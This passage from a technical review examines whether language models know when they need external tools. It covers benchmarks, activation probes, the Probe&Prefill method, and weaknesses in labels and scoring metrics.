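Li and colleagues report a strong positive correlation between self-awareness and task success, but on internal tasks, the correlation between acting accuracy and completion rate across the 18 models is about −0.77. The models that used tools less on these tasks tended to complete fewer of them. Some tasks labelled internal may be easier with a tool. The completion rates are also oddly grouped, with seven very different models between 58% and 61% and the other eleven between 83% and 97%. A difference in how the researchers ran or judged the two groups would explain this split better than a difference in ability. GPT-5 failed 39% of the tasks that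 it supposedly needed no tool for, which makes its low tool use on them harder to interpret.

GPT-5.5 and the DeepSeek-V4 models are the newest with published KAware scores. GPT-5.5 did worse than GPT-5 on internal tasks in both trials, although it completed many more of them.

### Does the statement predict the call?

Each task falls into one of four groups, depending on whether the model was right or wrong in each of the two trials. The next table shows the percentage of internal tasks in each group. The last two columns, calculated from the others, show how often a model called a tool after saying in the other trial that it needed none, and how often it called one after saying that it needed one.

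| Model | Said no need, no call | Said no need, called | Said need, no call | Said need, called | Call rate after "no need" | Call rate after "need" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55 | 39 | 3 | 3 | 41 | 43 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 45 | 10 | 22 | 67 | 69 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14 | 22 | 27 | 37 | 61 | 58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 3 | 42 | 8 | 47 | 94 | 85 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 8 | 32 | 40 | 28 | 55 |
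| Qwen3-max | 6 | 7 | 12 | 75 | 55 | 86 |

GPT-5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Pro were about equally likely to call a tool whether or not they said they needed one. GPT-5's last figure is rough because it said it needed a tool on only 23 internal tasks, while GPT-5.5's is based on 127. GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-max were worse at saying when they needed no tool, but their calls followed their statements more closely. These figures pool one-step and longer tasks, which models treat differently, so the link between stated need and tool calls may be stronger or weaker within one kind of task.

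The gap also appears when tools are needed. On external tasks, Qwen3-235B without reasoning named exactly the right tools 97% of the time, but on 45% of those tasks it then failed to call the right set, nearly always because it left out a tool. On hybrid tasks, GPT-5 named exactly the right tools 82% of the time but called exactly the right ones only 9% of the time, both skipping needed tools and calling unnecessary ones.

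Wu and colleagues used another method and found similar differences between models. They asked each model questions such as "Do you need help?", without mentioning any tool, and then let it decide whether to search. GPT-OSS-120B's searches mostly matched its answers, Llama-3.2-3B's did not, and GPT-5.5 sometimes searched after reporting no need.

In other settings, models do act on their own estimates. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* reports that models' decisions were roughly rational given their estimated chances of success, but poor because those estimates were too optimistic. The study wasn't about tool calls, but it shows that models' actions can match their stated estimates.

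### Reasoning, longer tasks and distractors

Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models better at judging when they need a tool. Much of their evidence compares different models, such as Gemini 3 Flash with Gemini 3 Pro. Three models in the study ran both with and without reasoning, which is a fairer comparison. On internal tasks, they scored as follows:

| Model | Knowing: without → with reasoning | Acting: without → with reasoning | Joint score: without → with reasoning |
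|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 → 45 | 23 → 14 | 25.7 → 21.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 8 → 25 | 45 → 19 | 13.7 → 21.4 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 39 → 40 | 22 → 22 | 28.1 → 28.7 |

Reasoning made Claude and Qwen3-235B more likely to say they needed no tool, but also more likely to call one. It had almost no effect on Qwen3.5-397B. On external tasks, where more calls are better, reasoning raised Qwen3-235B's acting accuracy from 57% to 97%. So reasoning seems to have increased this model's tool use in general instead of making it more selective.

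Internal tasks with several steps were much harder than those with one. GPT-4o said it needed no tool for 66% of one-step tasks, 5% of chained tasks and none of the parallel ones. The scoring explains part of this drop, since marking even one tool "true" reduces the score to zero. But if GPT-4o rejected each tool independently 66% of the time, it would still reject both tools in a two-tool task 44% of the time. Its actual rates were far lower, so the extra steps must also have made the model more inclined to say it needed tools.

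Li and colleagues also added ten distractor tools to the list, taken where possible from the same service as the original tools. In all three groups of tasks, models got both trials right less often. On external tasks, they often still knew that they needed tools but chose the wrong ones. On hybrid tasks, the share of cases in which a model named the right tools but called the wrong ones fell by 16 to 18 points, mostly because models now got both trials wrong. On internal tasks, the distractors mainly affected what GPT models said they needed and what Gemini models did.

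### Is it a mistake to use a translator you have been given?

Suppose a developer gives a model a translation tool, and a user asks for a translation. KAware counts a call to the tool as an error because the model can translate by itself. But the developer presumably supplied the tool for a reason, perhaps because it uses the company's approved vocabulary, and the model may be complying with the developer's wishes. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025), a framework for evaluating agents, lists as errors both using tools for tasks that require none and ignoring available tools that directly solve the problem, so it could count either choice as an error here.

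A model can also say that a tool isn't essential and then use it without contradicting itself, just as people who can add up a bill in their heads still use calculators. KAPRO's first prompt asks what is essential, but its second gives no rule for when to use a tool, so a model can answer the first correctly and still have a reason to use one.

Models seem to infer from the tools they are given what they are supposed to answer. Paturi and colleagues gave six models 500 questions, nearly all of which the models could answer without tools, and offered a related tool that couldn't help. The share of correct answers fell from 98% to 64%, and models often failed without calling the tool. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite could name the anemometer when it had no tools, but with a weather lookup available it replied that it could only provide weather information. When the researchers added an instruction saying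 that tools were optional and did not limit what the model could answer, Gemini's share of correct answers rose from 23% to 64%. But with that instruction, GPT-OSS-20B called the tool on only 72% of the questions that needed it, down from 94%.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash both called tools more than three quarters of the time on KAware's internal tasks. On ToolFailBench's controls, Claude made no needless calls and DeepSeek made them on about 1%. Instructions may also explain this difference, because KAware's prompt, unlike Soni's, doesn't tell models when not to call a tool. The controls also ask about concepts that the tools don't cover, while KAware's internal tasks come with tools designed for them.

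Needless calls still take time and money, and *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* points out that this adds up when an agent makes dozens of decisions in a session. A needless call can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) corrupted the results of a web search, a code executor and a second language model acting as an assistant. On average, the 14 models they tested adopted the false result more than a third of the time with each tool, and 68% of the time with web search. The models often gave up answers that they got right without tools, sometimes after stating the correct answer in their reasoning. Because the researchers corrupted the results deliberately, the study shows how much damage a bad result can do, but not how often this happens in ordinary use.

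A needless tool call can waste money, but that doesn't show that the model misjudged its own abilities. KAware's acting trial doesn't mention cost, so a model can't know whether the developer would rather save money or have it use the tool. The acting scores on internal tasks are better evidence that models habitually use whatever tools are available than that they don't know when they need one.

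Compliance explains the knowing scores less well, because that prompt asks directly whether the model's own abilities are enough. Qwen3-max answered that it needed at least one tool on 87% of internal tasks. Running it without tools would show whether it was wrong, but KAware's labels are based on the six criteria and are the same for every model. Compliance also doesn't explain calls to tools that can't help. According to *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, even top models called a tool on about 20% of the BFCL queries for which only irrelevant tools were available.

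### Asking first changes what the model does

KAPRO keeps its two trials separate, so what a model says in one can't affect what it does in the other. Cheng and colleagues ran both in the same conversation. They reused their arithmetic problems and TruthfulQA questions, on which they had already measured each model's need for a tool. They first required the model to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether it needed an external tool, then told it to answer the original request.

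To compare the answers with actual need, they used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). Let a be the number of queries where the model said "yes" and needed a tool, b those where it said "yes" and didn't, c those where it said "no" but needed one, and d those where it said "no" and didn't. Then

MCC = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(a + c)(d + b)(d + c)).

A score of 1 means every answer was right, and 0 is the average for random answers. In the table, "contradicted" is the percentage of queries where the model's action didn't match its answer. "Changed" is the percentage where its decision about whether to call a tool differed from the one it made when it wasn't asked first.

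| Model | Arithmetic: MCC | Arithmetic: contradicted | Arithmetic: changed | TruthfulQA: MCC | TruthfulQA: contradicted | TruthfulQA: changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.20 | 2 | 49 | 0.05 | 13 | 21 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.23 | 4 | 30 | 0.19 | 36 | 35 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.07 | 5 | 18 | Undefined | 0 | 27 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.23 | 20 | 29 | −0.04 | 10 | 27 |

The models' answers predicted actual need poorly, but the models mostly acted on them. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a model tends to stay consistent with a "yes" or "no" once that answer is part of the text it is continuing. In the most extreme case, Llama-3.1-8B said "no" to all 817 TruthfulQA questions, which makes the MCC undefined because a + b is zero. It then never searched, so its answers and actions agreed perfectly. When it wasn't first asked whether it needed to search, it searched on 220 of the questions, including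 98 where it needed to.

Some of the changes may have come from having an extra exchange before the task, whatever it was about. The study reports no test of this, such as asking an unrelated yes/no question first. Either way, a model's decisions after being asked whether it needs a tool do not reliably predict what it does in ordinary use, where users rarely ask that before giving it a task. For the same reason, Cheng and colleagues warn that tests like MetaTool and MeCa may give results that differ greatly from how models actually behave.

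## Do a model's internal activations show whether it needs a tool?

Cheng and colleagues asked models whether they needed a tool, and the answers poorly predicted which queries the models got wrong. A model's activations could still contain information about this need that its answers don't reflect, so researchers record the activations and train probes to predict tool need from them. Most of these probes do better than chance, but only some of the possible explanations involve the model knowing its own limits.

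### How a linear probe works

Each layer of a language model computes a list of numbers for every token, 4,096 of them in Llama-3.1-8B. Researchers usually take the list for the last token of the prompt, because by then the model has processed the whole request but has not yet written anything. They record this list, h, for several hundred queries and label each query, for example 1 if the model failed it without tools and 0 if it succeeded.

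They then fit a weight for each number in the list, plus a constant b. The probe's estimate of the probability that a query needs a tool is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = w · h + b.

Here w · h is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight. The weights define a direction, and the further a query's activations lie along it, the higher p is. With only two activations, weights of 2 and −1, and b = −0.5, a query with activations 1.2 and 0.4 has z = 1.5 and p ≈ 0.82.

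A probe with thousands of weights, trained on a few hundred examples, can match its training labels by accident, so only its results on queries held out of training count as evidence. The usual metric is AUROC, the chance that the probe gives a higher p to a random query that needs a tool than to a random one that doesn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

### A direction from two contrasting prompts

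Li and colleagues, who built the MeCa benchmark, also developed MeCo, a method that finds a direction in the model's activations without any labels for tool need. They had a commercial language model write queries about tool use, each with a "Yes" or "No" answer and a short explanation. The tested model then processed each example twice, once with an instruction to imagine being an assistant with strong "meta-cognition", constantly aware of its own limitations, and once with an instruction to imagine being one with weak meta-cognition, often unaware of them.

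The researchers recorded the activations at each token of the answer under both instructions and subtracted one set from the other. The probe is the first principal component of these differences, the direction along which they vary most. Fewer than ten queries gave enough tokens to train it.

MeCo prompts the model to say whether it needs a tool, then measures how far its activations at the first word of the answer, "Yes" or "No", lie along the direction. Correct "Yes" answers tended to score higher than wrong ones, and correct "No" answers lower than wrong ones. The score also depends on which word the model gives, so each word has a separate threshold, set on labelled data. MeCo changes a "Yes" that scores below its threshold to "No", and a "No" that scores above its threshold to "Yes".

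The table gives the percentage of correct decisions. For the middle column, the researchers set a threshold on the probability of "Yes" relative to "No" instead of using the direction. The MetaTool rows use the short prompt. The MeCa-Tool row averages the six tasks and both prompts for Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B.

| Queries | Model's own answer | Threshold on the probability of "Yes" | MeCo |
|---|---|---|---|
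| MetaTool, Llama-3-8B | 58.3 | 62.7 | 74.0 |
| MetaTool, Llama-3-70B | 68.8 | 73.7 | 79.6 |
| MetaTool, Mistral-7B | 68.5 | 73.1 | 74.7 |
| MeCa-Tool, average | 63.3 | 67.4 | 72.5 |
| MeCa-RAG, Llama-3-8B | 63.0 | 75.0 | 76.0 |
| MeCa-RAG, Mistral-7B | 84.0 | 84.0 | 86.0 |

MeCo improved on the models' own answers in every row, but the simple probability threshold alone achieved nearly half of the average gain on MeCa-Tool and almost all of Llama's gain on MeCa-RAG. A model that answers "Yes" too often will improve under almost any fitted threshold. MeCo also fits two thresholds, while the simpler method fits one. On MetaTool, Llama-3-8B's gain from MeCo fell from 16 points to 3 with the long prompt, and the gains after fine-tuning were between 0.5 and 3.5 points.

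Li and colleagues call the probe's accuracy near-optimal, but this is its accuracy at telling the two instructions apart. A model can write differently when told to act self-aware without becoming more aware of its limits. MetaTool and MeCa also use the same labels for every model, so the gains show closer agreement with a fixed answer key rather than with what each model can do. The best evidence that the direction captures something general is that thresholds set on MetaTool also worked on the two MeCa tasks that list no tools. On those tasks, Llama-3-8B's scores with the short prompt rose from 65% to 72% and from 50% to 69%.

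### Reading the need before the model writes

*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* trains its probes on labels from each model's own runs without tools. The researchers combined the activations from all layers at the prompt's last token, which gave between 59,392 and 663,552 numbers per task. They fitted each probe on 900 When2Tool tasks, with a penalty on large weights to reduce overfitting, and tested it on 2,250 others. Each of the last three columns gives the AUROC for tasks of one difficulty level.

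| Model | All tasks | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

These scores are high, and 90 training tasks were enough for an AUROC of at least 0.81 on every model. The probes' accuracy was 85% to 89%, which is less impressive for Qwen3-1.7B than for the others. That model fails about three quarters of the tasks, so always predicting that it needs a tool would be right about three quarters of the time.

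The researchers also compared the Qwen3-4B probe with asking the model whether it could solve the task alone. When they used each signal to control tool calls, at a matched rate of about 0.76 calls per task, the model got 90.4% of tasks right with the probe and 87.1% with its own stated judgement. The researchers conclude that the activations contain information that the model fails to put into words. But the probe had also learned from 900 labelled examples of the model's successes and failures, and the model had no such feedback when it answered.

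### Turning the signal into fewer calls

Their method for controlling tool calls, Probe&Prefill, compares p with a threshold. If p is lower, the software starts the model's response with "I can solve this directly without using a tool." Otherwise, it starts the response with "I need to use a tool for this question." The model continues from that sentence but can still do the opposite. The extra step takes less than a millisecond because the model computes the activations anyway.

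With the threshold at 0.5, the six models made 38% fewer calls on average than with no instruction and lost 1.7 points of accuracy. The individual results varied widely.

| Model | Accuracy with no instruction | Accuracy with Probe&Prefill | Change in calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 88.2 | 88.3 | −21% |
| Qwen3-4B | 89.2 | 88.5 | −38% |
| Qwen3-14B | 93.7 | 92.4 | −45% |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.1 | 90.1 | −52% |
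| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.5 | 69.7 | −36% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83.1 | 88.3 | −34% |

The method worked well on three of the Qwen models, but Qwen3-32B lost 4 points. It failed on Llama-3.1-8B, which lost almost 10 points. Simply prompting Llama-3.1-8B to use tools sparingly cut its tool calls by 23% and raised its accuracy by 2 points.

Llama-3.3-70B's improvement can't be due to the probe's judgement. Moving the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 switched many tasks from one opening sentence to the other, yet the model's tool calls fell only from 2,976 to 2,804 and its accuracy stayed between 88% and 89%. The model mostly ignored the instruction in the sentence, so starting with either sentence probably helped it in some other way. Without this model's gain, the average loss of accuracy would be about 3 points.

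A similar doubt applies to the reduction in searches on multi-hop questions, which require combining several facts. On one such dataset, Probe&Prefill cut Qwen3-4B's searches by 56%, from 670 to 297, while accuracy rose from 36.4% to 39.2%. But a prompt that made tool use mandatory also cut searches to 312, with 36.0% accuracy. Most of the reduction therefore came from stopping repeated searches, which doesn't require knowing which questions need a search.

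### Separate directions for need and action

If a model's activations show that it needs a tool, we still have to explain why it often doesn't call one. Cheng and colleagues trained one probe to predict whether a model needed a tool and another to predict whether it would call one. They did this at every layer and at each of the last 20 tokens of the query, using the arithmetic problems and TruthfulQA questions they had already labelled with ten no-tool runs per model. They scored the probes on the held-out 30% with the MCC, as they had scored the models' yes/no answers.

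The action probe scored at least 0.4 at most positions on both kinds of query. The need probe reached 0.4 across broad regions on arithmetic for most models, but only in much smaller regions on TruthfulQA. Cheng and colleagues explain that a harder arithmetic problem usually looks harder, while the difficulty of a factual question is hard to judge from its wording.

They then measured the angle between the two directions using the cosine similarity,

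cos(w_need, w_action) = (w_need · w_action) / (|w_need| |w_action|),

which is 1 when the directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. In some middle layers the directions partly agreed, especially for the Qwen models on arithmetic. At the last token in the late layers, which determine what the model writes next, they were nearly at right angles. For Llama-3.1-70B, the similarity in the final layer was −0.018 on arithmetic and 0.026 on TruthfulQA. Two random directions among 8,192 numbers typically have a similarity of around 0.01 in size, so these values are close to what unrelated directions would give.

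Cheng and colleagues interpret this as a "knowing-doing gap", in which the model represents the need for a tool but that information doesn't affect its decision to call one. The published counts for the arithmetic problems give an MCC of only about 0.22 between Qwen3-8B's calls and its actual need. Two probes trained on labels that agree so little will tend to point in different directions, so the angle between them adds less to the behavioural results than it seems to.

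The researchers also compared three values for each query: the measured need, the need according to the probe, and the action. Most mismatches between need and action arose between the probe and the action, meaning the probe had the need right and the model did something else. An accurate probe makes this result almost automatic. Each value has only two options, so when the need and the action differ, the probe must agree with one of them. The share of mismatches that arise between the probe and the action is therefore the probe's accuracy on the queries where the model chose wrongly. An equally accurate classifier that had never seen the model's activations would put the errors in the same place.

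Cheng and colleagues tested a remedy that forced a tool call when the need probe predicted a need and blocked the call otherwise. The mismatch rate then equals the probe's error rate. The table gives the percentage of held-out queries with a mismatch. The middle column gives the rate a model would have if it never called a tool, calculated from the share of all queries that needed one.

| Model and queries | Model decides | Never call | Probe decides |
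|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 41.6 | 14.4 | 9.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, TruthfulQA | 30.5 | 26.3 | 19.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 37.8 | 40.6 | 14.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 28.7 | 27.9 | 15.9 |

The probe beat both alternatives every time. But in the most striking case, Qwen3-8B on arithmetic, taking the calculator away was enough to gain 27 of the 32 points of improvement. The Llama result on arithmetic is much better evidence that the probe can distinguish between queries.

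### Predicting whether a tool will help

A model may need a tool that would not improve its answer, so Wu and colleagues trained separate estimators for need and for utility. Each is a small neural network, which can detect patterns that a linear probe can't, and takes the last token's final-layer activations as input. The table gives the AUROC on their three web-search tasks.

| Model | Entities: need | Entities: utility | User queries: need | User queries: utility | BFCL: need | BFCL: utility |
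|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Mistral3.1-24B | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.81 | 0.72 |

Need was easier to predict than utility in 13 of the 18 comparisons, but the average scores were close, at 0.68 for need and 0.63 for utility. Scores varied more between models and tasks, and several of the need scores for Gemma and Mistral were indistinguishable from guessing. Wu and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound because they used only one layer. However, final-layer probes on the When2Tool tasks scored between 0.86 and 0.93, so the choice of layer is unlikely to explain all of the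 difference between the two sets of results. Need seems to be harder to predict for real questions than for tasks that a program generated at three levels of difficulty.

Utility should be harder to predict, because it depends on what the search returns and how well the model uses it. With a description of the tool added to the estimator's input, the average AUROC fell slightly, to 0.61.

Calling a tool based on need alone can therefore make results worse. When Mistral made its own choices, it used a calculator on 5% of word problems and scored 0.51. When the need estimator controlled calculator use, Mistral used it on 43% and scored 0.43, because the calculator usually hurt its results more than it helped.

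### From "decodable" to "knows"

The claim that models already know when they need a tool depends on a chain of four statements:

1. A probe can predict from a model's activations which queries the model will get wrong without a tool.
2. The probe does this by reading something about the model's own ability, and not just features of the query.
3. The model can use that information when it decides whether to call a tool.
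4. A model that has this information available knows when it needs a tool.

There is good evidence that a model's activations can be used to predict whether it needs a tool, at least for the open models in these studies. Only the companies that run closed models can record their activations, so outsiders can't run the same test on them. Whether successful prediction shows that a model "knows" it needs a tool depends on the definition of "know". If the word means only that the information is present in the activations, prediction is enough, and there is no need to show that the model uses the information. But that definition gives no grounds for saying that the model fails to act on what it knows, since the information may never have been available to the process that picks the next word.

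No experiment has yet shown that models use the information about need in their activations when deciding whether to call a tool. Cheng and colleagues shifted activations along the action direction in cases where the model had chosen wrongly. This reversed 66% to 100% of those decisions, so the action direction does influence tool calls. They did not run the same test on the need direction because they argue it would be meaningless, since no output faithfully shows what a model believes internally. They accept that their evidence about need is only correlational. But shifting activations along the need direction and counting tool calls would at least show whether the information affects the decision. Probe&Prefill doesn't settle this either, because it measures need with a probe and gives the result to the model as a sentence.

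### Is the probe just reading the length of the numbers?

It is hardest to show that the activations represent the model's own ability. In When2Tool, longer numbers and invented names are more common in harder tasks, so a probe could rely on these cues. A model has to represent a number's length to multiply it, so the activations must contain that information whether or not they also represent the model's limits.

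A probe could predict the model's failures well even if the only useful information in the activations were the length of the numbers. The labels, which come from runs without the tool, would teach the probe the length at which this model starts to fail. The probe would then encode this limit, but the model itself might not. A person who reaches for a calculator when they see eight-digit numbers also goes by length, but they have learned from experience which lengths are too hard.

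The AUROC within each difficulty level partly answers the objection. A probe that only separated small numbers from huge ones would do little better than chance among the easy tasks, but this one scored between 0.86 and 0.96. However, each level mixes 15 types of task with 50 test tasks each, and a model may be bad at a whole type, such as computing hashes. If a model failed 90% of the easy tasks in three types and 10% in the other twelve, for example, a probe that recognised only the type of task would have an AUROC of about 0.83. Scores within a single type and level could rule this out, but *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* doesn't report them.

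The researchers also tested whether the probes transfer to new tasks. They trained probes on three of the five task types in each category and tested them on all five, and the trade-off between accuracy and tool calls stayed about the same. This is a mild test because most of the types were familiar and cues such as invented names recur within a category. In a separate test, they applied the Qwen3-4B probe, without retraining, to six sets of factual questions written for other purposes, where its AUROC was 0.67 to 0.80. Number length can't explain that result, so it is the best evidence that the probe detects something more general. The drop from 0.95 on When2Tool also suggests that much of the original score came from features specific to that benchmark.

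The other two studies also show that the signal shrinks when the obvious cues are gone, though for most models it doesn't vanish. Cheng's need probes were weaker on TruthfulQA, where the wording reveals little about difficulty. With Wu's entity prompts, which differ only in the name, need was fairly predictable for three of the six models and much less so for the others.

Most of these studies lack a classifier that receives only the text of the query and is trained on the same labels as the probe. If such a classifier did as well as the probe, the activations would add nothing. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* compares its main probe with one trained on difficulty levels, but that probe also uses activations, so the comparison doesn't fill this gap. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison doesn't show the main probe to be "independent of surface difficulty cues".

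Wu and colleagues come closest to running the missing control. They trained T5-large, an older and much smaller language model, to predict from the text alone whether GPT-OSS-120B would need a search on the entity questions. Its predictions led to 348 searches on 500 questions, close to the 351 from the estimator that reads activations, but the score was 0.71 rather than 0.78. Searching on 348 questions picked at random would also have scored about 0.71, so T5-large had learned almost nothing useful.

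This favours the activations, but part of the margin may come from differences between runs, because the paper's tables give different scores for the same estimator (0.76 and 0.78 for GPT-OSS-120B, 0.69 and 0.79 for Llama-3.2-3B). T5-large may also never have learned how obscure most of these names are. A larger model would estimate this better, and it could do so without any information about GPT-OSS-120B in particular.

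A fairer test would train one probe on Qwen3-14B's activations and another on those of a second strong model, Llama-3.3-70B, to predict which questions Qwen gets wrong. If the Qwen probe predicted clearly better, Qwen's activations would contain information about Qwen's abilities in particular. If the two probes did equally well, both would be detecting how hard the question is for language models in general.

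## How far can the labels and scores be trusted?

Every score in these tests, and every probe trained on them, depends on labels that mark which queries need a tool. Language models and programs produced many of those labels. People checked some of them, but the checks covered different things.

### What people checked

Li and colleagues, who built MeCa, write that people reviewed every query for validity and for fit with its category. They don't report the number of reviewers, how often reviewers agreed or how many queries the reviewers rejected, so readers can't tell how strict the review was.

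Li and colleagues, who built KAware, had three annotators with doctoral-level training label 400 tools as external or internal without seeing the automatic labels. The annotators' majority label matched the automatic one 90.41% of the time. Since 90.41% of 400 is 361.64, which isn't a whole number, the figure must be an average or leave out some of the tools.

The annotators applied the same six criteria as the software, so their agreement shows that the software applied the criteria much as people would, but not that the criteria identify what a model can do alone. The single agreement figure also doesn't show how reliable the labels are in the smaller group. KAware has 26,616 external tools and only 1,286 internal ones. If the software had mislabelled 2% of the external tools as internal, those errors would make up about two fifths of the internal group.

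The annotators also inspected 141 finished tasks, checking the description, the labels and how the tools depended on one another. They approved 136, or 96.45%. This time they could see the existing labels, and it is easier to accept a label than to produce one independently. They did not run models on the tasks, so their approval doesn't conflict with GPT-5's failure on 39% of the internal ones.

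Ross and colleagues give conflicting figures for When2Call. They say 92% of the questions are sound in one place and 82% in another, and that 94% of the answers are sound. By their counts, 91 of 100 questions and 147 of 150 answers (98%) are sound. The 82% is correct only for questions that the tool can't answer, and the 94% is correct only for the prepared follow-up questions.

The next table separates the groups. The last column gives an approximate 95% range for the true share, given the size of the sample.

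| Items checked | Sound | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| KAware: external tasks | 49 of 49 | 93–100% |
| KAware: hybrid tasks | 40 of 44 | 79–96% |
| KAware: internal tasks | 47 of 48 | 89–100% |
| When2Call: questions with a missing detail | 50 of 50 | 93–100% |
| When2Call: questions the tool can't answer | 41 of 50 | 69–90% |
| When2Call: prepared follow-up questions | 47 of 50 | 84–98% |

The tool couldn't answer any of the nine flawed When2Call questions. Six were vague or referred to something they hadn't introduced, but this doesn't change the correct response. The other three were partly answerable without a tool, which undermines the rule that every direct answer is made up. Ross and colleagues describe a similar question, which asks for a specific forecast of tree growth in Yellowstone National Park. A model can reply that the trees will grow a moderate amount, which is vague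 but not wrong. The published counts don't cover the 1,295 questions that kept their original wording, so they don't show how often Mixtral was right that those needed a tool.

Ross's team plans to have another language model filter out such flaws. The people who inspected the data used a checklist of errors seen in earlier versions, and a filter built on that checklist could also miss errors that aren't on it.

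### What label errors do to small differences

If a share e of the labels is wrong, a model that makes every decision correctly scores 1 − e. Wrong labels can shift the gap between two models by up to 2e, because one model may match all the wrong labels while the other matches none. With 3.5% of labels wrong, the shift could reach 7 percentage points, though it will usually be much smaller because most models will match some wrong labels and miss others. But these effects may not cancel out, because a model trained on the labelling model's output may share its mistakes.

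In the version of When2Call that uses a judge model, GPT-4-Turbo beat GPT-4o by nine questions out of 300, or 3 points. If flaws are as common there as in the hand-checked sample, about 18 of the 100 questions that the tool can't answer are flawed, though most of those flaws leave the label correct. With only 300 questions, a gap of nine could also be chance, so the ranking of these two models is unsettled.

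### What a fixed answer would score

A score means little until it is compared with what a program would get by always giving the same answer. In MeCa's Tasks 2 and 3, "no" is the correct reply both to the 100 test queries that need no tool and to the 100 that need a different one, so a program that always answers "no" scores

(100 + 100) / 300 = 66.7%

on the 300 test queries of either task. With two prompts, before and after fine-tuning, the unaided answers of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B earned 16 scores on these two tasks, and 11 of them are lower than that.

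With the long prompt, the method raised Mistral-7B's score on Task 2 from 42.3% to 66.7%, one of its largest gains, but answering "no" to every query would also score 66.7%. The published figures don't show whether the method turned nearly every answer into "no" or sorted the queries with some skill. Separate scores for the three groups would show which happened.

Cheng's arithmetic test shows the same problem with actual tool calls. Cheng and colleagues published these counts for Qwen3-8B on 4,000 problems:

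| | Called the calculator | Did not call |
|---|---|---|
| Needed it | 438 | 140 |
| Did not need it | 1,526 | 1,896 |

The usual measures follow directly:

- Accuracy, the share of decisions that match the labels, is (438 + 1,896) / 4,000 = 58%.
- Precision, the share of calls that were needed, is 438 / (438 + 1,526) = 22%.
- Recall, the share of needed calls that the model made, is 438 / (438 + 140) = 76%.

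The Matthews coefficient, which is 1 for perfect decisions and averages 0 for random ones, is

(438 × 1,896 − 1,526 × 140) / √(1,964 × 578 × 3,422 × 2,036) ≈ 0.22.

A model that never called the calculator would match the labels on (1,526 + 1,896) / 4,000 = 86% of the problems. Its accuracy would be far higher than Qwen3-8B's, even though it would miss every problem that needed the tool. Its recall would be zero and its Matthews coefficient undefined.

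The same calculations for all four models give a different ranking from accuracy alone. All columns are percentages except the last.

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy of never calling | Precision | Recall | Matthews coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 58 | 86 | 22 | 76 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-4B | 73 | 79 | 34 | 30 | 0.16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62 | 59 | 56 | 26 | 0.15 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 46 | 48 | 47 | 25 | −0.07 |

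Qwen3-4B has the highest accuracy, but Qwen3-8B's calls match its needs slightly more closely. Neither does well by the standard Cheng and colleagues use for their probes, which treats a coefficient of 0.3 to 0.5 as moderate to good.

The Matthews coefficient also depends on the mix of queries. Qwen3-8B called the calculator on 76% of the problems that needed it and 45% of those that didn't. If exactly half the problems had needed the calculator, the same two rates would have given a coefficient of 0.32 instead of 0.22.

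F1, which combines precision and recall, can hide even larger differences. In one of Li's comparisons, Llama-2-7B answered "yes" to almost every MetaTool query and was right 51% of the time, while Llama-3-8B was right 72% of the time. Both had an F1 of 67%.

A useful report would therefore give the four counts, or at least the call rate on each kind of query and the number of queries of each kind. Readers can calculate the other measures from those. The report would also include the Matthews coefficient, which is a good single summary, and the scores for always calling and never calling. It would include final answer accuracy too, because none of the other measures shows whether the calls helped.

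### The same model in different formats

Each of the four main ways benchmarks collect a model's decision adds its own errors. The model may answer a yes-or-no question, choose among prepared responses, write free text that another model classifies, or make a tool call that software tries to run.

Yes-or-no questions are easy to score, but the results are sensitive to small changes in format. Llama-3-8B lost 20 points when Li's team reversed the order of "Yes" and "No", and its accuracy fell from 72% to 63% when they left out the explanation. Accuracy was 62% when they asked it to reason before answering, partly because it sometimes reached a conclusion that contradicted its reasoning. Mistral-7B stayed between 70% and 74% in all four formats tested on it. A difference between two models may therefore come from how well each handles one wording.

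When2Call's multiple-choice version takes the model's answer to be whichever of four prepared responses the model assigns the highest probability, rather than asking it to pick a letter. Longer responses tend to have lower probabilities because each extra token multiplies the total by a number below 1, so Ross and colleagues also report accuracy corrected for length. Llama 3.1 70B gets 46% with the correction and 38% based on the published response counts, which were apparently made without it.

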